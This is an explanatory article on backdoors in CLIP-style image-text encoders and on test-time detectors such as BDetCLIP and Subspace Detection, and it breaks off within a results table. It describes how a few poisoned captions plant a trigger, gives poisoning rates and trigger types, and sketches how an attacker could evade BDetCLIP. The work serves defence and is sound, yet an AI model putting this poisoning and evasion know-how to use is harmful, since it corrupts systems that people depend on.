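# Detecting backdoor-triggered images at inference in vision-language encoders

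## How a trigger misleads an image-text encoder, and what a test-time detector does

A vision-language encoder is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that turn their inputs into vectors in a shared space, where an image and a fitting description lie close together. The best-known example is OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021. Image search, content moderation and automatic labelling all use such encoders, and many systems that answer questions about pictures use the image network to process them. An attacker can plant a backdoor in an encoder by adding a small number of altered examples to its training data. The encoder then works normally on ordinary images, but it maps any image containing a particular pattern, the trigger, close to a text that the attacker chose. A test-time detector is a program that examines each image as it arrives and flags those that probably contain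 a trigger, without changing the encoder's weights.

### One space for images and text

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Its image encoder is either a convolutional network (a ResNet) or a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into square tiles and processes them as a sequence. Its text encoder is also a transformer. Both encoders end in a projection to an embedding, a vector with the same number of dimensions for images and text, and CLIP rescales every embedding to length one.

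Closeness in this space means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Here $f(x)$ is the embedding of an image $x$, $g(t)$ is the embedding of a text $t$, and $\phi(x,t)=\cos(f(x),g(t))$ is their similarity.

Training proceeds in batches of $N$ pairs, with $N$ equal to 32,768 in the original run. CLIP computes the similarity of every image in the batch with every caption in it, which makes $N^2$ combinations, of which only $N$ are real pairs. The loss falls when the real pairs become more similar and the other $N^2-N$ combinations less so. Niu, He and colleagues (2024), in *BDetCLIP*, a paper on one of the detectors, write it as

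$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\phi(x_i,t_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\phi(x_i,t_j)/\tau}}+\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\phi(x_j,t_j)/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\phi(x_i,t_j)/\tau}}\right)$$

The first sum treats each image as a multiple-choice question with the $N$ captions as options, and the second does the same for each caption with the $N$ images as options. CLIP learns the temperature $\tau$ along with its other parameters, and a smaller $\tau$ makes slight differences in similarity count more. Radford and colleagues capped $1/\tau$ at 100 to keep training stable.

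The same machinery labels images. A user writes one sentence per class, usually "a photo of a [class]", and embeds each sentence with the text encoder. An image then gets the class whose sentence lies closest to it, and a probability for each class $i$ out of $c$:

$$p(y=i\mid x)=\frac{e^{\phi(x,T(i))/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{c}e^{\phi(x,T(j))/\tau}}$$

where $T(i)$ is the sentence for class $i$. This is zero-shot classification, so called because nobody has to supply labelled examples of the classes. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes, which matched the original ResNet-50 that had learned from 1.28 million labelled images. The sentence frame helps a little: it raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3% over the bare class name, since web captions are seldom a single word.

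Two features of this procedure matter for backdoors. First, a user can compute the embeddings of the class sentences once and store them, so a running classifier often needs only the image encoder. Second, with $1/\tau$ at 100, small gaps in similarity produce near-certain predictions, so an attacker does not have to move an embedding far. If an image has similarity 0.28 with one class and 0.24 with another, the odds of the first class over the second are $e^{4}$, or about 55 to 1.

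### How a few captions plant a backdoor

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, were the first to backdoor an image-text encoder. Their attacker picks a target class, such as basketball, and finds training captions that contain the word. The attacker then pairs those captions with unrelated photographs, pastes the same small checkerboard patch on each photograph, and adds the pairs to the training data. The attack worked even though some captions fit the class poorly, including one that described a hoop on the side of a rural home.

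Those photographs share only the patch, and their captions share little besides basketball, so the model can most easily lower the loss on these pairs by learning an image feature that responds to the patch and moves the embedding towards the region where basketball captions lie. In principle, the text encoder could instead move the caption embeddings towards those of the photographs. Carlini and Terzis used many different captions to prevent this, reasoning that it is simpler for the model to shift the embeddings of one kind of image than those of every caption in the set.

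The new feature has no effect on clean images because they lack the patch, and the untouched pairs, which vastly outnumber the poisoned ones, keep the rest of the embedding space intact. None of the backdoored models had significantly lower zero-shot accuracy than a normal one, so testing a suspect encoder on a standard benchmark does not reveal the backdoor.

An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning very little data. Carlini and Terzis (2021) poisoned 300 of the 3 million pairs in Conceptual Captions, a public dataset of captioned web images, or 0.01%. Their patch was 16 by 16 pixels and covered under 1% of a 224-by-224 image. About half of their attacks on zero-shot classification succeeded at that rate. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) reports almost perfect success at the same rate. In the 2021 experiments,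 a larger dataset gave little protection. 300 poisoned pairs worked about as well among 3 million as among 50,000, though 75 pairs became less effective once the dataset passed a million. Larger models were easier to backdoor than small ones. With more than roughly 300 poisoned pairs, placing the patch at random positions made the attack much stronger. The trigger then worked wherever it appeared in a test image, so a defender cannot assume it will be in a corner.

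*Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) lists other sources of backdoors besides poisoned web pages: fine-tuned models that strangers publish, outsourced training, and encoders behind a closed interface. Most users cannot afford to train an encoder, so they use someone else's. An attacker who does the fine-tuning does not need to keep the poisoning rate low, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy put the trigger on 10% of the training images in their tests. That is a thousand times the 0.01% rate, so it helps to check which poisoning rate a published detection result is based on.

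Carlini and Terzis found that the embeddings of two unrelated natural images typically have a similarity of about 0.1. For two triggered images, the similarity was 0.78, about five standard deviations above the expected value. Even if one photograph shows a dog and the other a motorway, their embeddings are very similar because the trigger largely determines them. Test-time detectors therefore look for an embedding that matches the target text suspiciously well and reflects little of the picture.

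### The shapes a trigger can take

For the simplest attacks Niu and colleagues write the triggered image as

$$x^{*}=(1-M)\odot x+M\odot\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the trigger pattern, $M$ is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Five families recur in tests of detectors.

- A patch trigger, often called BadNets after the first paper to use it, replaces a small block of pixels, so $M$ is 1 inside the block and 0 elsewhere.
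- A blended trigger lays a semi-transparent pattern over the whole image, with $M$ a small constant everywhere.
- A warping trigger, as in the attack WaNet, bends the image slightly along a fixed smooth field and adds no pattern at all.
- A sinusoidal trigger adds a faint periodic wave to the brightness, visible at most as regular stripes.
- A sample-specific trigger differs from image to image, because a separate network computes it from the image that will carry it.

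Besides choosing a trigger's shape, an attacker can optimise the pattern so that its embedding already resembles those of natural images or text from the target class. These triggers are the hardest to detect. In results tables, the suffix "LC" stands for "label-consistent" and describes the poisoned pairs, not the trigger. The attacker adds the pattern only to images that already show the target class, so every caption is true and a human reviewer would find nothing wrong.

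### What the detector has to decide

A detector is a function $\Gamma$ of one image and the suspect encoder, with two possible outputs:

$$\Gamma(x;f,g)=\begin{cases}1\ (\text{flag}) & \text{if } s(x)>\epsilon\\ 0\ (\text{pass}) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $s(x)$ is the detection score and $\epsilon$ is the threshold. Detectors differ in how they define $s$. For some, a low score is suspicious, so the inequality is reversed. One example is BDetCLIP, which compares an image with matching and off-topic class descriptions.

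Niu and colleagues define the best detector as the one that makes the fewest mistakes over a test set, counting missed triggered images and falsely flagged clean images equally. They assume the defender sees only the embeddings the encoder returns and does not know the encoder's architecture, the trigger or the target class. In practice, an operator who downloads an encoder usually does not know whether it has a backdoor either, and if it has none, every flag is a false alarm.

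Some other backdoor defences act before the model is deployed. If the training data are available, one can search them for poisoned pairs before training, and Huang, Erfani and colleagues report cleaning a dataset of about 3 million pairs in 15 minutes on four graphics processors. Model scanners, such as *CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) and *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), give a single verdict on the encoder, which a buyer can use to decide whether to accept it. A test-time detector is for someone who will run the model regardless, perhaps because there is no alternative or because the scan was inconclusive.

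Purification, like detection, works on one image at a time and can use the same evidence, but it outputs a changed image instead of a verdict on whether the image contains a trigger. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, for instance, search for the region whose removal shifts the embedding most, paint over it and pass the repaired image to CLIP.

### Measuring a detector, with nine images

Researchers judge detectors by rates that are easiest to see in a small example. Suppose a detector scores nine images, four triggered and five clean. Higher scores are more suspicious, and the threshold is 0.55.

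| Image | Kind | Detection score | Label from the encoder | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | triggered | 0.9 | target class | yes |
| B | triggered | 0.8 | target class | yes |
| C | clean | 0.7 | correct | yes |
| D | triggered | 0.6 | target class | yes |
| E | clean | 0.5 | correct | no |
| F | triggered | 0.4 | target class | no |
| G | clean | 0.3 | correct | no |
| H | clean | 0.2 | wrong | no |
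| I | clean | 0.1 | correct | no |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of triggered images that the detector flags, here three of four, or 75%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean images that it flags, here one of five, or 20%. Both depend on the threshold. At 0.35, the detector flags all four triggered images and two clean ones, for a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 40%. At 0.75, it flags two triggered images and no clean ones, for a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 0%.

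AUROC, the area under the curve of TPR against FPR as the threshold varies, does not depend on a single threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen triggered image has a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. The table has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs of one triggered and one clean image. Images A and B each outscore all five clean images, D outscores four and F outscores three. That is 17 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means the score separates the two kinds of image but gives the clean ones the more suspicious values.

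Two further measures describe the whole system, encoder and detector together. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that end up in the target class. In the table, it is 100% without the detector and 25% with it, because only image F gets through. Clean accuracy is the share of clean images that the system labels correctly. The encoder alone gets four of five right, or 80%. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts any flagged image as a classification failure, whether or not it carries a trigger. Under this rule, the false alarm on image C lowers clean accuracy to 60%. The rule is strict but fair, since a user whose image is rejected gets no answer.

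A detector can miss triggered images without a matching rise in ASR, because a trigger does not always fire. In one traffic-sign test by Huang, Li and colleagues, the detector caught 523 triggered images and missed 109. The trigger had succeeded on 89.51% of the caught images but only 48.98% of the missed ones. Many of the misses were therefore harmless, and the TPR of 82.75% understated the detector's effectiveness in use.

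### Four questions about the system to protect

Before comparing scores, an operator can rule out many detectors by checking whether the text encoder is available, whether the task has a fixed list of classes, whether any images are known to be clean, and whether there is a second model they can trust.

Many systems use only CLIP's image encoder. LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, combines a CLIP image encoder with a language model that handles the text. Without CLIP's text encoder, an operator cannot test an image against reworded captions, so the method in *Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP* cannot be used. That method relies on the finding that triggered images match the exact target caption but not sentences with the same meaning. BackdoorIDS needs only the image encoder and the single image being tested.

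Zero-shot classification includes a class list, but open-ended search and captioning do not, which rules out detectors that depend on one. BDetCLIP sums a difference over every class, so it cannot run without the list, and methods that alter an image and check whether its label changes need a label to compare. A fixed class list also eases the previous requirement, because an operator with only brief access to the text encoder can embed all the descriptions in advance and store them.

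A detector may use clean reference images to set the threshold, train an auxiliary network or show what normal embeddings look like. Huang, Li and colleagues argue that detectors of this sort depend heavily on how closely the reference images resemble the encoder's original training data, which the user of a third-party encoder seldom knows. A few hundred images from the system's own traffic are useful for setting the threshold, provided somebody has checked them.

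*From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a separate vision-language model to audit a suspect network, which requires no clean data. This method depends on the auditor being trustworthy. Huang, Erfani and colleagues found that the Conceptual Captions dataset already contained a backdoor that nobody had planted on purpose, and that a popular open-source CLIP model had learned it. Two encoders trained on the same web data may well share a trigger, in which case their agreement on an image is not evidence that it is clean.

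## Comparing an image with matching and off-topic descriptions

BDetCLIP compares each incoming image with two sets of sentences, one that describes each class accurately and one that names each class but continues with unrelated text. A clean image usually fits the accurate sentences noticeably better, while a triggered image fits both sets about equally well, so the detector flags images for which the difference is small. In the ICML 2025 version of *Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting*, Niu, He and colleagues present BDetCLIP as the first detector that protects a backdoored CLIP model while it is in use.

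### Writing the two sets of sentences

A language model writes both the matching and the off-topic descriptions. For the matching ones, which they call benign prompts, Niu and colleagues showed GPT-4 an example for one class, goldfish, and then asked what attributes help to identify the next class. The example has about a sentence each on the fish's colours, body shapes, fins, scales and swimming habits. The instruction also rules out statements that fit too many other classes, such as that goldfish are living things.

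For the off-topic set, GPT-4 receives a much shorter instruction to write one random sentence of no more than ten words that has nothing to do with the class. For goldfish, it wrote "The bright sun cast shadows on the bustling city street." The detector puts the usual classification sentence, "A photo of a goldfish," in front of it. The authors call the combined text a malignant prompt, meaning only that the added sentence spoils the description, not that the text is harmful.

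The off-topic text keeps the class name because an attacker ties the trigger to the name of the target class. A triggered image should therefore still match a text that contains this name, whatever follows it. Without the name, triggered images would probably lose their match as clean images do, and the two would be harder to tell apart.

### The detection score

Let $b_j^1,\dots,b_j^m$ be the $m$ descriptions of class $j$ and let $r_j$ be the off-topic text for that class. With $f$ for the image encoder and $g$ for the text encoder, as before, the detection score is

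$$s(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{c}\left[\cos\Big(f(x),\ \tfrac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}g(b_j^k)\Big)-\cos\big(f(x),\ g(r_j)\big)\right]$$

For each class, the detector averages the embeddings of the $m$ descriptions into one vector and measures the image's similarity to it. It then subtracts the image's similarity to the off-topic text for the same class. Because the defender does not know the image's true class, the detector sums these differences over all $c$ classes to get the score $s(x)$. It flags the image if $s(x)$ is below the threshold $\epsilon$, which the operator sets with a few clean images.

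The table below gives invented numbers for a system with three classes. The first image is a clean photograph of a goldfish. The second is the same photograph with a trigger patch whose target class is banana.

| Image | Class | Similarity to descriptions | Similarity to off-topic text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | goldfish | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Clean | banana | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
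| Clean | basketball | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Triggered | goldfish | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Triggered | banana | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Triggered | basketball | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

The clean image scores 0.09 and the triggered image 0.01, so a detector with a threshold of 0.05 flags only the triggered one. The triggered image is closest to banana in both columns, so the attack works, but the banana descriptions fit it hardly any better than a text that changes the subject.

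The formula becomes simpler because CLIP's embeddings all have length one, which makes each cosine a dot product. If $\hat b_j$ is the averaged description embedding of class $j$, rescaled to length one, then

$$s(x)=f(x)\cdot d,\qquad d=\sum_{j=1}^{c}\big(\hat b_j-g(r_j)\big)$$

The vector $d$ does not depend on the image, so an operator can compute it once, store it and score every image with a single dot product. BDetCLIP flags images whose embeddings do not point far enough along $d$ in the embedding space.

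This form also shows that the image's own class matters little when the list is long. In the three-class example, goldfish contributes 0.05 of the clean image's 0.09. If the list had 1,000 classes and each of the other 999 still contributed 0.02, the score would be about 20, and goldfish would account for only about 0.25% of it. On a benchmark like ImageNet, the score therefore mostly measures how strongly an embedding responds to object descriptions in general.

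### Why triggered images react less to the change of text

Niu and colleagues attribute the difference to the trigger's lack of meaning. A typical trigger is a simple pixel pattern that the encoder has learned to connect with the target class, but it has no colour, shape or habit that a detailed description could match. A photograph of a real goldfish does match a description of fins and scales. Replacing that description with a sentence about a street therefore changes the clean image's similarities a good deal and the triggered image's similarities very little.

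In *BackdoorIDS*, Huang and colleagues give a separate but consistent explanation based on attention, the weights that determine how much each part of an image contributes to the embedding. They found that both patch and blended triggers, when active, take nearly all of the attention, and the image's ordinary content contributes almost nothing.

For ImageNet, Niu and colleagues plotted an image's 1,000 similarities to the descriptions next to its 1,000 similarities to the off-topic texts. The two distributions are closer together for triggered images than for clean ones, and the score relies on this difference.

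Another of their experiments complicates the explanation. They took the backdoored encoders and used each set of texts in place of the standard class sentences for ordinary zero-shot classification. Clean accuracy on ImageNet was about 54% with the standard sentence, 47 to 48% with the descriptions and 27 to 31% with the off-topic texts. Clean images do suffer when the text goes off topic, as the explanation requires. (The descriptions also lower accuracy, so an operator should keep the standard sentence for labelling and use the descriptions only for detection.)

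However, changing the text also affected the results for triggered images, sometimes strongly. For a label-consistent patch aimed at the class ant, the attack success rate was 97.1% with the standard sentence, 75.2% with the descriptions and 11.6% with the off-topic texts. For the same kind of patch aimed at banana, the corresponding rates were 97.4%, 0.4% and 78.5%. BDetCLIP still separated triggered from clean images well in both cases, with AUROCs of 0.979 and 0.931.

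These results are compatible. The label depends only on which class comes first, whereas the score adds up small differences over 1,000 classes, so the top class for a triggered image can change without much change in the sum. But the results also mean that "insensitive to text" is too strong a description of triggered images, and that the detector's success does not prove the explanation given for it. *Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP* describes a detector that exploits the loss of the match when the target text changes, an effect that the BDetCLIP paper plays down.

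The experimental set-up may also have helped BDetCLIP. In the main attack, Niu and colleagues replaced the captions of the poisoned images with the standard sentence for the target class, and every off-topic text opens with a sentence of the same form. A triggered embedding may therefore lie close to the off-topic texts partly because of this shared wording. An attacker who kept natural captions from the web, as Carlini and Terzis did, would not create this overlap. The experiments do not separate this effect from the one Niu and colleagues propose, so it is unclear how much the shared wording contributes to the score.

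### How Niu and colleagues tested it

Most of the tests use OpenAI's CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder. Niu and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder on 500,000 random pairs from Conceptual Captions, after adding a trigger to 1,500 of the images and changing their captions. The poisoning rate was 0.3%, thirty times the lowest rate that Carlini and Terzis found effective on the full dataset. They also trained a CLIP model from scratch on all 3 million pairs, of which 1,500 (0.05%) were poisoned.

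With the standard class sentence, the triggers for ant and basketball succeeded on 97.1 to 99.7% of images. This high success rate probably makes detection easier, because a trigger that almost always works leaves little ordinary content in the embedding. A trigger that works half the time might be harder to detect, though it would also do less damage.

The triggers were a patch, a blended pattern and label-consistent versions of both. On ImageNet, the target class was ant, banana or basketball. Niu and colleagues also tested two smaller benchmarks, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Caltech-101 (everyday objects and animals). The target was baklava on Food-101 and dalmatian on Caltech-101. They put the trigger on 30% of the test images, or 15,000 of 50,000 on ImageNet, 7,575 of 25,250 on Food-101 and 740 of 2,465 on Caltech-101.

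Triggered images would rarely make up nearly a third of a real system's traffic. But AUROC does not depend on prevalence, and none of the ImageNet figures changed by more than 0.002 when the authors raised the share to 50% and then 70%. The high share would affect the fraction of flags that are correct, which AUROC does not measure.

The table gives BDetCLIP's AUROC for each combination.

| Test images | Image encoder | Target class | Patch | Blended | Patch-LC | Blended-LC | Average |
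|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | ant | 0.990 | 0.943 | 0.979 | 0.942 | 0.964 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | banana | 0.930 | 0.932 | 0.931 | 0.991 | 0.946 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | basketball | 0.984 | 0.932 | 0.992 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/32 | ant | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.903 | 0.972 | 0.942 |
| Food-101 | ResNet-50 | baklava | 0.941 | 0.977 | – | – | 0.959 |
| Caltech-101 | ResNet-50 | dalmatian | 0.977 | 0.989 | – | – | 0.983 |

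An average AUROC of 0.946 means that in 5.4% of random pairs of a clean and a triggered image, the detector rates the clean one as more suspicious. This is a good result for a detector given no information about the trigger or the target class. However, the AUROC varies in ways an operator cannot predict. With the same encoder and patch, it is 0.990 when the target is ant and 0.930 when it is banana.

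The detector does somewhat worse on patches with ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, than with ResNet-50. With ant as the target, the AUROC drops from 0.990 to 0.930 on the plain patch and from 0.979 to 0.903 on the label-consistent one, while both blended triggers become slightly easier to detect. Results for other transformer-based CLIP models should be closer to the ViT-B/32 row than to the ResNet-50 rows. Both encoders are small CLIP models, and Niu and colleagues name the restriction to CLIP as the main limitation of their work.

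For the model trained from scratch, with banana as the target, the AUROC was 0.928 on patches, 0.966 on blended triggers and 0.896 on label-consistent triggers, an average of 0.930. It was 0.927 on a sample-specific trigger, which fits the method because the score depends only on how the trigger changes the embedding, not on what the trigger looks like.

The paper also reports a test on ImageNetV2, a newer set of test images for the same 1,000 classes, with the encoder listed as ViT-B/32 and the target as banana. The AUROC was 0.930 on patches and 0.932 on blended triggers, the same to three decimals as for ResNet-50 on the original ImageNet images. Such a close match would be surprising for a different encoder and different photographs, so this test should be given little weight as independent support.

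The AUROC was far lower, at 0.694, on a trigger optimised to resemble the target class, so the figures in the table apply only to triggers not designed to look natural.

### How the wording changes the result

The off-topic sentence has to be short. Niu and colleagues measured the AUROC at different maximum sentence lengths on the encoder with an ant backdoor.

| Longest off-topic sentence | Patch | Blended | Patch-LC | Blended-LC | Average |
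|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 words | 0.987 | 0.887 | 0.966 | 0.959 | 0.950 |
| 20 words | 0.981 | 0.777 | 0.952 | 0.920 | 0.908 |
| 30 words | 0.980 | 0.644 | 0.955 | 0.868 | 0.862 |

The difference hardly affects detection of patch triggers, but the AUROC on blended triggers drops from 0.887 to 0.644, not far above chance. The paper's explanation is that a long stretch of unrelated text drowns out the class name. Triggered images then lose their similarity to the off-topic text as well, and their scores rise towards those of clean images. The off-topic sentence should therefore be just long enough to disturb clean images, and ten words is the shortest limit tested.

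The detector does better with more descriptions per class. The average AUROC was 0.950 with one description, 0.959 with three and 0.964 with five. Again the gain is mostly on blended triggers, where the AUROC rises from 0.887 to 0.928, while on plain patches it only rises from 0.988 to 0.991. The single-description figures are almost identical to the ten-word row in the table above, so the sentence-length test probably used one description per class. With five descriptions, the loss from a long sentence may be smaller.

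They also replaced each set of texts with the standard class sentence to see what that set contributes. Without the off-topic sentences, the average AUROC fell from 0.964 to 0.862, and on the blended label-consistent trigger it fell from 0.942 to 0.684. Without the descriptions, the average fell to 0.928, but the AUROC on that same trigger rose to 0.974. The off-topic sentences thus contribute more to detection than the descriptions do. An operator who wants the simplest version could compare the standard sentence with the same sentence plus ten unrelated words, and would lose about 0.04 of AUROC on average.

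No single choice of text was best for every trigger, and the operator does not know which trigger to expect. A bad choice hurts detection of blended triggers most, so it makes sense to use the text that suits them, which is short off-topic sentences and several descriptions per class. The published AUROCs do not include the spread over different draws of the random sentences, so small differences between settings may be noise.

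### Class lists and unexpected images

The score is a sum over classes, so it grows with the number of classes. A threshold that suits 1,000 classes doesn't work for 101, and an operator who adds or removes classes has to recompute $d$ and choose a new threshold. Dividing the score by the number of classes would keep it on a similar scale, but the direction of $d$ would still change with the list of classes.

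The operator of an image search engine, which has no class list, could borrow one, such as the 1,000 ImageNet names, because an image's own class contributes so little to a sum over that many names. This might work reasonably well, but Niu and colleagues evaluated the detector on classification benchmarks, where nearly every clean image shows one of the listed classes. A live system also receives screenshots, scanned documents and pictures of things not on any list. Descriptions of objects may fit such images no better than random sentences do. The detector would then give them low scores and flag them, even though they carry no trigger. Before relying on the detector, an operator should run it on a sample of real traffic and check what it flags.

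When there are only a few classes, a random off-topic sentence that happens to match a clean image can cause a false alarm. Suppose the three-class system receives a clean photograph of a basketball court beside a busy street in bright sun. In this invented example, the image has a similarity of 0.23 with the basketball descriptions and 0.18 with the off-topic text for that class, a difference of 0.05. For banana, the similarities are 0.12 and 0.11, a difference of 0.01. But the off-topic text for goldfish is about a sunny street, so the image has a similarity of only 0.11 with the goldfish descriptions and 0.16 with the off-topic text, a difference of −0.05. The total is 0.01, the same as for the triggered image in the earlier example, so the detector flags a harmless photograph. With 1,000 classes, one such match would have little effect on the total. With three, the operator should read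 the off-topic sentences and replace any that describe scenes the system is likely to receive.

An attacker who knows the method is a more serious problem. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated attacker could use their findings to get past the detector, and they leave robustness to such attacks for future work. The score is a dot product with a fixed vector $d$, so an attacker who can guess the class list can ask a language model for similar sentences, compute an approximate $d$, and train the encoder so that the embeddings of triggered images also point along it. The operator's exact sentences would differ, but two sets of descriptions of the same classes may well give similar vectors, so keeping the sentences secret gives only limited protection.

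### What it costs to run

The operator pays for the text once, before any images arrive. Niu and colleagues recorded the time and cost for the 101 classes of Food-101, using two models that are now old. GPT-4 wrote the descriptions in about 15 minutes for $2.38 and the off-topic sentences in about 2 minutes for $0.12. GPT-4o, a cheaper model, wrote both in 7 minutes for $0.48. At the same rate per class, the text for ImageNet's 1,000 classes would cost about $25 with GPT-4 and $5 with GPT-4o.

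A small open model also works well enough, which helps an operator who cannot send a class list to an outside company. Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B took 25 to 29 minutes to write both sets of text. The AUROC was 0.947 on patches and 0.983 on blended triggers with Llama's sentences, and 0.983 and 0.963 with Mistral's. GPT-4's sentences gave 0.941 and 0.977 on Food-101, so the language model seems to matter much less than the length of the off-topic sentence.

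BDetCLIP scored the 50,000 ImageNet test images in 3 minutes and 8 seconds, or just under 4 milliseconds per image. It encodes each image only once, which a system that classifies images has to do anyway. Niu and colleagues also timed three rival detectors, all of which alter the image and run it through the encoder repeatedly. The fastest of these took just over 9 minutes.

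## Checking whether a match survives rewording of the label

Subspace Detection, introduced by Song, Zheng and colleagues in *Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP* (2026), changes a caption's wording but keeps its meaning, and looks only at the class the encoder predicted for the image. BDetCLIP instead changes what a text is about and adds up the effect over every class. Subspace Detection collects paraphrases, translations and restyled spellings of the predicted caption and measures how far the image's embedding lies from them. A clean photograph of a banana stays close to almost any sentence that means "a photo of a banana". A triggered image with banana as its target class is close to the exact caption but not to the rewordings, so the detector flags images that lie far from them.

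### Deep and shallow matches

Sentences with the same meaning have similar embeddings. Song and colleagues assume that these embeddings fill a small region with far fewer dimensions than the whole space, and they call this region the text manifold. They call an image a deep match if it is close to both its predicted caption and the region around that caption, and a shallow match if it is close only to the caption.

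To see whether clean and triggered images differ in this way, they reworded the predicted caption by paraphrasing it, translating it or changing its font. A text encoder receives characters, not typefaces, so the font change presumably swaps ordinary letters for styled ones, such as script capitals. They then measured the Euclidean distance from each image's embedding to the original caption and to the reworded one. Triggered images were sometimes closer to the original caption than clean images, which they attribute to overfitting. After rewording, the distance grew sharply for triggered images, while clean images remained close.

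Their explanation is that poisoning adds a shortcut from the trigger to the target text and leaves the rest of what CLIP has learned intact. The poisoned pairs push triggered images only towards the captions in those pairs. By contrast, a photograph of a banana matches its caption because CLIP was trained on many images of bananas described in many ways.

### From one caption to a detection score

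Let $t$ be the caption that the encoder ranks first for image $x$, and let $z_t=g(t)$ be its embedding. A translation program or a language model such as GPT-4 generates $m$ rewordings of $t$, and the text encoder $g$ embeds them as $z_1,\dots,z_m$.

The detector then applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, to the original and the rewordings together. If $\mu$ is the mean of these points and the columns of $U$ are the top $K$ directions, the result is a flat $K$-dimensional subspace

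$$S=\{\mu+Ua : a\in\mathbb{R}^K\}$$

which approximates the region of sentences that mean the same as $t$.

Many points in $S$ are about equally far from clean and triggered images, so the detector concentrates on a part of it. For each rewording $i$, the vector $z_i-z_t$ points from the original caption to the rewording. The detector samples new points further out in the same direction, which have the form

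$$z=z_t+\lambda(z_i-z_t),\qquad \lambda>1$$

Setting $\lambda=1$ would give the rewording itself. The detector keeps a sample only if its cosine similarity to $z_t$ is close to that of the real rewordings. Without this filter, the samples could fall in a part of the space that contains no sentence with the same meaning.

A Gaussian distribution fitted to the remaining samples describes the chosen region. Since one Gaussian may fit poorly, the detector repeats the sampling and fitting $L$ times and combines the results into a mixture. It draws $n_s$ points $u_1,\dots,u_{n_s}$ from this mixture, and the detection score is the image's average distance to them:

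$$s(x)=\frac{1}{n_s}\sum_{i=1}^{n_s}\lVert f(x)-u_i\rVert_2$$

The detector flags any image that scores at or above the threshold $\epsilon$. The operator sets $\epsilon$ using a small clean reference set from the same task, and doesn't need to know the trigger or the target class.

It may seem odd to sample beyond the rewordings when the rewordings themselves are available. Some algebra shows why it helps. Suppose the samples are centred on $m_\lambda=z_t+\lambda(v-z_t)$, where $v$ is the average embedding of the rewordings. The squared distance from the image to this centre is $1+\lVert m_\lambda\rVert^2-2f(x)\cdot m_\lambda$, and

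$$f(x)\cdot m_\lambda=f(x)\cdot v-(\lambda-1)\big[f(x)\cdot z_t-f(x)\cdot v\big]$$

An image therefore gets a low distance if it is similar to the rewordings, and is penalized if it is more similar to the original caption than to the rewordings. An overfitted trigger produces this extra similarity to the original caption. With $\lambda=1$ there is no penalty.

In this invented example, the encoder labels a clean image and a triggered image as banana. The clean image has a similarity of 0.26 with the caption and 0.24 with a rewording of it, while the triggered image has similarities of 0.30 and 0.19. The caption and its rewording have a similarity of 0.9 with each other.

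| Point from which the distance is measured | Clean image | Triggered image | Triggered minus clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact caption | 1.22 | 1.18 | −0.03 |
| The rewording ($\lambda=1$) | 1.23 | 1.27 | +0.04 |
| Beyond the rewording ($\lambda=1.5$) | 1.30 | 1.37 | +0.07 |
| On the other side of the caption ($\lambda=-0.5$) | 1.27 | 1.20 | −0.07 |

The triggered image is closer than the clean image to the exact banana caption, but farther from the rewording. Moving 1.5 times as far from the caption, past the rewording, nearly doubles that gap. If the detector instead samples in the opposite direction, away from the rewordings (last row), the triggered image is much closer than the clean one, and a detector that flags distant images would flag the clean image.

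### Results on seven attacks

Song and colleagues backdoored an open-source CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder, using 500,000 image-caption pairs from Conceptual Captions. They used seven attacks: a patch, a blended pattern, a sinusoidal trigger (SIG), the warping attack WaNet, Carlini and Terzis's attack, TrojVQA (first designed for models that answer questions about images) and BadCLIP, which optimises its trigger to resemble the target class.

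The test images came from ImageNet-1K, the standard set, and from two sets that show ImageNet classes in other styles. ImageNet-R contains paintings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings. Paper Notes, a website that summarises conference papers, gives these average AUROCs over the seven attacks.

| Detector | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
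|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace Detection | 0.922 | 0.858 | 0.873 |
| Paraphrase only | 0.686 | 0.651 | 0.649 |
| Font change only | 0.600 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| Translation only | 0.589 | 0.538 | 0.543 |
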